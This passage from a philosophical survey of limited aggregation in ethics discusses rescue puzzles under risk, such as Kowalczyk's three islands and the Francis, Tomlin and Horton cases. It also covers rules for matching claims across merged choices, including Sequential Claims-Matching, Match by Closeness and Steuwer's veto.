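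Wu also suggests that we may combine reasons across choices that affect the same person, but not across choices that affect different people. If so, we should plan across Parfit's series, where every act affects everyone, but decide each day separately in the rescue case. This division has some appeal for anyone who cares about the separateness of persons. But it doesn't solve the puzzle about 5,000 and 6,000 turns, and if you follow it you still rescue only half as many people as you could.

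### Three islands in the fog

Kowalczyk's puzzle involves a single choice, so neither perspective can resolve it. In it, you command a ship carrying medicine. Without the medicine, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on island C will each lose a finger. Death and losing an arm are close enough in severity to aggregate, and so are losing an arm and losing a finger, but death and losing a finger aren't. You are near one island and could reach a second with some delay, which would be stressful for the people waiting there. The third is out of reach. Because of fog, you can't tell which of three equally likely positions you are in.

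| Closer island | Farther island | Limited aggregation | Anti-aggregation | Full aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 death) | B (1,000 arms) | Farther | Closer | Farther |
| B (1,000 arms) | C (1,000,000 fingers) | Farther | Closer | Farther |
| C (1,000,000 fingers) | A (1 death) | Farther | Farther | Closer |

A limited aggregationist would head for the farther island whatever her position, so it seems she should also do so when she doesn't know it. Kowalczyk calls the principle behind this step Statewise Dominance: if you should choose one action over another however the uncertainty turns out, you should choose it before you find out.

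Each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever island you head for, but the rescue will be delayed if you choose the farther one. By the Better-Prize Principle, a chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one, so heading for the closer island gives everyone a better prospect. By Ex-Ante Pareto, you should not choose an option whose prospect is worse for everyone affected. Together, these two principles imply that you should head for the closer island, while Statewise Dominance and limited aggregation imply that you should head for the farther one.

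Norcross, Dougherty and Horton all argue from the assumption that it can be reasonable to accept a tiny risk of death for a small benefit. Larry Temkin has considered denying this. Kowalczyk's puzzle doesn't need the assumption, because nobody's chance of rescue changes. Even someone who cared only about avoiding the worst possible outcome would have no reason to prefer the delay. The other two views, anti-aggregation and full aggregation, don't conflict with the three principles here because, as the table shows, neither favours the farther island in every position.

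### Prospects or results

Kowalczyk considers rejecting the Better-Prize Principle much less plausible than the alternatives and sets that option aside. That leaves two ways to extend limited aggregation to risk. An ex ante version looks at each person's prospects beforehand, discounts the harm she might suffer by its probability, and applies the relevance test to the discounted harms. An ex post version applies the test separately to each possible outcome, using the full size of the harms, and then averages the results.

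Under the ex ante version, the captain should sail to the closer island, which violates Statewise Dominance. She knows that if the fog lifted, she would head for the farther island whatever she saw. The ex ante version even implies that she should turn down a free look at her position, because everyone's prospects are better if she doesn't know it.

This version also gives very little weight to people who face small risks. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying, which is presumably irrelevant to Ted's certain death, so on the ex ante version you should save Ted. Johann Frick accepts that this version is incomplete and adds a separate reason to promote well-being. Francis replies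 that this reason would have to favour saving the 800 New Yorkers without ever favouring preventing headaches over preventing deaths, so an account of it would already be the theory of limited aggregation under risk that we were looking for.

The ex ante version doesn't solve Parfit's problem either. Nothing in his series is uncertain, so discounting has no effect, and a person who follows the view one act at a time will make everyone's prospects worse. So the view respects Ex-Ante Pareto in single choices but can violate it over a series. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) finds the same fault in ex ante prioritarianism, a different theory that gives extra weight to people with worse prospects.

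Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, rejects the ex ante approach for non-aggregative theories and defends an ex post one. On an ex post version of limited aggregation, the captain should sail to the farther island, even though this violates Ex-Ante Pareto. Rational, self-interested islanders would vote unanimously to replace her, which is awkward for anyone who wants to justify her choices to each person they affect.

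Vaccination raises the same difficulty. Suppose a vaccine would protect a hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination may be in every child's interest beforehand. Yet some children are practically certain to die, so if the disease isn't bad enough to be relevant to death, the ex post version of limited aggregation forbids the programme. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine will turn out not to have been in the interest of the children who die.

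Dougherty's antidote case is harder for the ex post version to handle. With the strengths used earlier, 1,000 for a death and 0.001 for a headache, a one-in-a-billion risk of death weighs 0.000001, which is less than the headache. So if you are treating a single victim, you should choose the antidote that also cures the headache. But if you must choose one antidote for twenty billion victims at once, somebody is practically certain to die, so the headaches become irrelevant and you should choose the other antidote. On this version, then, the right antidote depends on whether you treat the victims separately or all together, even though each victim's risk is the same.

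Some philosophers combine the two approaches. In *Risks and weak aggregation*, Walen (2020) denies that all cases call for the same model. Walen uses the ex ante model when people's claims on the agent align at the time she has to act, because those who might later have conflicting claims have a duty to waive them. Kowalczyk suspects that such views may inherit problems from both approaches and lack a single rationale. Francis instead separates the size of a claim from its relevance. A small risk of death gives someone only a small claim, but that claim is still relevant to another person's certain death, so the claims of enough New Yorkers can together outweigh Ted's.

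## What happens when separate choices are merged into one?

In most of the rescue cases so far, everyone on the same side has the same claim. Real groups are rarely so uniform. When a hospital funds one ward instead of another, the patients it helps usually have very different needs, and even those with the same condition suffer from it to different degrees. Voorhoeve states ARC only for simpler choices, but Tomlin argues that a relevance view confined to uniform groups would have no use outside philosophers' examples.

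Tomlin tests limited aggregation on mixed groups using three harms: death, severe impairment and mild impairment. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. But a mild impairment is not relevant to a death, so no number of mild impairments can outweigh a death.

### Which claim sets the standard?

Under ARC, a claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Suppose one group contains a dying person and some people with mild impairments, while the other contains people with severe impairments. Under the rule Tomlin calls Anchor by Strength, the mild claims don't count, because they are too weak to be relevant to the strongest claim overall, which is the claim against death. They do count under what Tomlin calls Anchor by Competition, which uses the strongest opposing claim. The mild claims don't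 compete with the claim against death, since a single rescue would satisfy both, but they do compete with the severe claims, to which they are relevant.

Anchor by Competition goes wrong in the following case. You can save either one dying person or ten people with severe impairments, and the ten's claims narrowly outweigh the one's. Then one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people with mild impairments join the ten. The billion's claims don't count, because they compete with a death. The one newcomer's claim does count, because it competes with severe impairments, and it may change which group you should save. In that case you should switch to the dying person's group, even though the other group gained a billion times as many new members. This breaches a principle that Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, on which equally strong claims should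 have equal weight in deciding which group to save.

Respect for the dying person doesn't help here, though defenders of ARC appeal to it when critics bring up irrelevant alternatives. You were already going to let him die to save the ten, and it is hard to see how saving a billion others as well would make that disrespectful.

Anchor by Strength measures every claim against the same standard, so it treats equal claims equally. But it breaches the Principle of Addition, on which adding a claim to a group cannot make that group less worth choosing over a fixed alternative. Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairments or ten facing severe ones. On this view, they should save the hundred, because mild impairments are relevant when a severe impairment is the strongest claim in play. The crew then learn that someone in that group is also dying. Mild impairments aren't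 relevant to a death, so they no longer count. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments. The ten severe impairments outweigh the death, so the crew should now save the ten instead.

Tomlin tries two repairs, and both breach the Principle of Addition. The first makes all mild claims irrelevant if any mild claim competes with a death. The second makes all mild claims relevant if any one of them is. Under the second rule, you should save a dying person rather than a crowd with mild impairments, but if someone with a mild impairment joins the dying person, you should save the crowd if it is big enough. The newcomer's claim is relevant to the equal claims in the crowd, so all the mild claims now count. Tomlin fears that no rule can satisfy both principles. If only the opposing group sets the standard for a claim, equal claims in different groups can face different standards. If everyone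 faces the same standard, a newcomer can raise it to the disadvantage of her own group.

### Two winners that lose together

The same difficulty arises when we merge two choices. Here is an illustration that uses Tomlin's ratios:

| Choice | One option | Other option | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 1 death | 1,000 mild | Prevent the death |
| Choice 2 | 100 mild | 10 severe | Prevent the 100 mild |
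| Merged | 1 death and 100 mild | 1,000 mild and 10 severe | Depends on the version |

If we match claims against particular opposing claims, the two groups that lost the separate choices win the merged one, contrary to what we might expect. The ten severe impairments outweigh the death, and the 1,000 mild impairments outweigh the other 100. Anchor by Strength gives the same result for a different reason. It ignores all the mild claims, which leaves the death against the ten severe impairments.

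Under Anchor by Competition, the winners still win. Their 100 mild claims count because they oppose severe ones, and they are enough to outweigh the ten severe claims. The losers' 1,000 mild claims don't count because they oppose a death. If we count none of the mild claims, the ten severe impairments outweigh the death. If we count all of them and compare like with like, the losers are also ahead on mild impairments. The winners stay ahead only because 100 mild claims count and 1,000 equally strong ones don't, which is the unequal treatment that Tomlin objects to.

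### Horton's dilemma

Horton (2018) uses this kind of reversal in *Always Aggregate* to pose a dilemma for every form of limited aggregation. Horton's cases involve lost arms and fingers, but the argument works just as well with Tomlin's harms.

Suppose you can save one dying person or prevent 1,000 mild impairments. You should save the dying person. Ten people with severe impairments then join each side. Since both sides have gained the same claims, it should still be permissible to save the dying person's side. It is, if we match the ten severe claims on one side with the ten on the other, which leaves the death against the mild impairments. But we could also match the opposing side's ten severe claims with the death, and its 1,000 mild claims with the dying person's ten companions. The dying person's side then loses both comparisons. The first horn of the dilemma is that if a view matches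 claims in this second way, identical additions to both sides can reverse which side we should save.

We can avoid the first horn by matching like with like, but the same two groups can also come from a merger. In separate choices, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and 1,000 mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones. Merging the losers and merging the winners gives a choice between one death with ten severe impairments and ten severe impairments with 1,000 mild ones. A view that saves the dying person's side then falls on the second horn, because it saves two groups that each lost separately. The final choice is the same whether or not it came from a merger, so no view can give both of the answers that the two cases seem to require.

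Horton also gives an example meant to show how bad the second horn is. Two buttons on your left let you save either the dying person or ten people with severe impairments. Two buttons on your right let you save either ten other people with severe impairments or 1,000 people with mild ones. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should save the ten on your left and then the 1,000 on your right. If your arms were slightly longer, it would have been permissible to press the other two buttons together, saving the dying person and the ten on your right. Horton finds it absurd that your duty should depend on your arm span.

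Full aggregation avoids both horns because it compares options by their totals. If one option has the larger total in each of two choices, it also has the larger total when the choices are combined, and adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the difference between them. Horton therefore concludes that we should always aggregate. But anti-aggregation also avoids both horns, because it favors the strongest claim in both the separate choices and the merged one. Horton's conclusion therefore also depends on rejecting the anti-aggregationist verdict that no number of people with paralysis could outweigh one death, which limited aggregationists already reject.

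### Matching claims locally

Under both of Tomlin's anchoring rules, relevance is global, so a claim counts either in the whole decision or not at all. Tadros (2019), in *Localized Restricted Aggregation*, argues that relevance is local. Preventing many small harms can't count against preventing a much larger one, but it can counterbalance other reasons for saving the person who faces the larger harm. In the lifeboat case, the 100 mild impairments can't weigh against a death, but they can weigh against severe impairments, so the crew has no reason to turn round.

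Tadros treats the way a death cancels a much weaker claim as one example of how the moral importance of one fact can depend on others. This supports the local view to some extent. If a mild impairment loses its importance because of its relation to a death, that alone is no reason to ignore it when it is compared with something else.

The local view still needs a rule for matching claims. Van Gils and Tomlin (2020), in *Relevance rides again*, propose one called Sequential Claims-Matching, which van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, also sets out. It works as follows:

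1. Find the strongest kind of claim still in play. If both groups contain such claims, match them one to one and set them aside.
2. If one group has some of these claims left over, look for opposing claims that are relevant to them. If there are none, or not enough to outweigh the leftover claims, save the group with the leftover claims.
3. If the opposing claims do outweigh them, set aside the leftover claims and just enough of the opposing ones to balance them.
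4. Repeat with the strongest kind of claim that remains. If only one group has any claims left, save that group. If neither does, the groups are tied.

To apply this to the merged choice in the table, suppose that nine severe impairments exactly balance one death, and nine mild impairments exactly balance one severe impairment. We first set aside the death and nine of the ten severe claims. Nine of the 100 mild claims then balance the last severe claim, which leaves 91. The side that had the severe claims still has all 1,000 of its mild claims, so it wins by 909 mild claims. Sequential Claims-Matching therefore accepts the reversal.

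It also faces the first horn of the dilemma. Suppose ten severe impairments are added to each side of a choice between preventing one death and preventing 1,000 mild impairments. Nine of the severe claims on the side of the mild impairments balance the death, and the tenth cancels one of the severe claims on the dying person's side. The mild claims easily outweigh the nine severe claims that remain there, so you should abandon the dying person, whom you would have saved before the additions.

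In Horton's sharper version of this case, the opposing side starts with a billion mild impairments. A million people with severe impairments then join the dying person, and only ten join the other side. Sequential Claims-Matching again requires you to switch away from him. A full aggregationist would also prevent the billion mild impairments, but she would have done so from the start. It is hard to accept that the dying person loses his rescue because a million people with serious claims joined his side. Van Gils is tempted to accept this result, arguing that the additions change the moral character of the dying person's group and, more importantly, of the competition between the two groups, so we have to redo the matching from the beginning.

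The procedure also doesn't specify which claims to use when two kinds of weaker claim could each balance a stronger one, and that choice can decide who wins. Van Gils considers letting the person with the strongest claim choose, and then extends this into a separate view, Strongest Decides. Under this view, the dying person in the merged choice would match his 100 companions against the ten severe impairments, leaving the 1,000 mild claims to be matched against his own. The original winners would still win. But as van Gils admits, this may breach Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, because only some of the mild claims are matched against a claim to which they are relevant. In Horton's case, the dying person would match severe claims with severe claims and save himself, so Strongest Decides avoids the first horn of the dilemma but not the second.

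Another problem is how to treat a leftover fraction of a claim. If two and a half weaker claims balance a stronger one, three weaker claims against one stronger claim leave half a weaker claim over. Van Gils thinks opposing claims need only be relevant to that half. But if the remainder were a thousandth of a very serious claim, a sore throat might be relevant to it and settle the whole decision.

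### Is the reversal so bad?

Hart replies to Horton that the first horn is devastating but avoidable, while the second is unavoidable but tolerable. The merged choice in the table shows why the second is unavoidable. It combines the table's first two choices, and the side with the dying person won both. But we can also divide it into one death against ten severe impairments and 100 mild impairments against 1,000, and the opposing side wins both of these. If a side that won two separate choices always won the merged one, you would have to save both sides, which is impossible. Every limited aggregationist who accepts the four separate verdicts must therefore reject Weak Additivity, the principle that if A is preferable to B and C to D, then A with C is preferable to B with D.

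Hart points out that Weak Additivity often fails when things interact. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and a football team whose players are each better than their opponents can still lose to a side that plays well together. Limited aggregationists already believe that claims interact, since they hold that a claim against death can make a weaker claim irrelevant.

Merging changes which claims compete. In separate choices, you can prevent the 1,000 mild impairments without giving up the chance to save the dying person, but you can't when they are on opposite sides of a single choice. Hart uses this to answer the button example. You face two choices if pressing one button leaves you free to press either button in the other pair, however long your arms are, but only one if the wiring means that saving one group commits you to saving another. This seems a good answer to the charge about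 arm span, but the wiring still affects whom you should save, even though it doesn't change anyone's injury.

To avoid the first horn, Hart proposes Match by Closeness, on which we match each claim with the closest relevant claim wherever possible. In Horton's case, the severe impairments on one side then cancel those on the other, and the dying person's claim prevails. Hart argues that this also lets us give better reasons to the people we don't help. It is better to tell someone that you can't prevent her paraplegia because you are preventing other people's paraplegia than because you are saving other people's fingers.

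Match by Closeness accepts the reversal in both mergers. In the table's case, the 100 mild impairments cancel 100 of the 1,000, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the death. Hart thinks this is far less troubling than the first horn. In Horton's sharper case, the dying person's side gains as many severe claims as the other side, plus many more, so it shouldn't become less worth choosing. In a merger that produces the second horn, one side gains more claims and the other gains stronger ones, so neither gain is better in every respect.

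Hart is right that the horns differ in this way. Someone who finds the first horn absurd relies on the idea that adding claims to a group can't harm the people already in it. The second horn is compatible with that idea, but it requires us to accept that what we owe people can depend on how their rescues are bundled.

### Combining local and global relevance

Steuwer (2021), in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, reaches a similar position with a different rule. The local condition is that claims can balance each other only if they are relevant to each other. Balancing starts with the strongest claims. A global condition also lets a person with a strong claim veto any kind of claim that is irrelevant to hers, if counting it would mean she is not rescued.

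In Horton's case, the dying person's side would win if the mild claims didn't count, so he can veto them and the first horn of the dilemma no longer applies. In the table's case, a veto wouldn't help him because the ten severe impairments outweigh his claim anyway. The mild claims therefore still count, and the verdict still reverses. Steuwer accepts this because merging changes the relations between people, and so changes the reasons we can give to those we don't save. Steuwer thinks an objection to merging would succeed only if a verdict changed when we merely scaled up a choice that affected everyone alike.

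The veto creates a problem of its own. Suppose a dying person and 100 people with mild impairments face ten people with severe impairments. On Steuwer's view, you should save the dying person's side, since the mild claims count in his favor and nobody on the other side can veto them. Now add one dying person to each side. The dying person on the opposing side can veto the mild claims, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the extra death, so you should switch sides. Steuwer defends this kind of switch by arguing that the mild claims would otherwise decide the case against someone who is dying. But adding the same claim to both sides has again reversed which side you should save, which seems to support Hart's complaint that Steuwer's view faces a version of the first horn.

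Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, combines the two kinds of relevance differently. Hart starts from a case of Kamm's in which you can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't settle who lives, but on a purely local view it does, because the two deaths cancel out. Hart agrees with Kamm about the sore throat but thinks that a hundred lost hands should break such a tie, even though no number of lost hands could outweigh a life. So Hart uses a strict local test for whether claims can balance each other, and a more lenient global test for whether a claim can be decisive. Since Hart still matches claims by closeness, this hybrid view still accepts the reversal. It also needs two thresholds, while other relevance views need one.

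Mann defends the relevance view more directly, arguing against Tomlin that its internal logic is sound and that a similar reply works against Horton. Mann notes that Voorhoeve had dealt with the contraction consistency charge by describing the options more finely. In the lifeboat case, this would make saving the hundred alone a different option from saving the hundred with a dying person among them. That may remove the formal inconsistency, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that the crew should turn round.

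A more recent argument makes the first horn harder to accept. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé explain Kamm's verdict by appeal to fairness. When two dying people's claims are tied, each has a claim to a 50% chance of rescue, and no number of sore throats can outweigh that. Suppose no number of mild illnesses can outweigh it either, but ten severe illnesses exactly balance a death, and 1,000 mild ones exactly balance ten severe ones. One group contains a dying person and ten people with severe illnesses. The other contains ten people with severe illnesses and 1,001 with mild ones. On a view that accepts the first horn, you should save the second group, because its severe illnesses balance the death and its mild ones outweigh the first group's severe ones. With one fewer mild illness, the groups would be tied, so that single illness deprives the dying person of a 50% chance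 of living.

Van Gils and Tomlin can accept this, because they would let a sore throat break a tie between two lives. But anyone who agrees with Kamm about the sore throat and accepts this explanation of why she is right can't escape Horton's dilemma by choosing the first horn.
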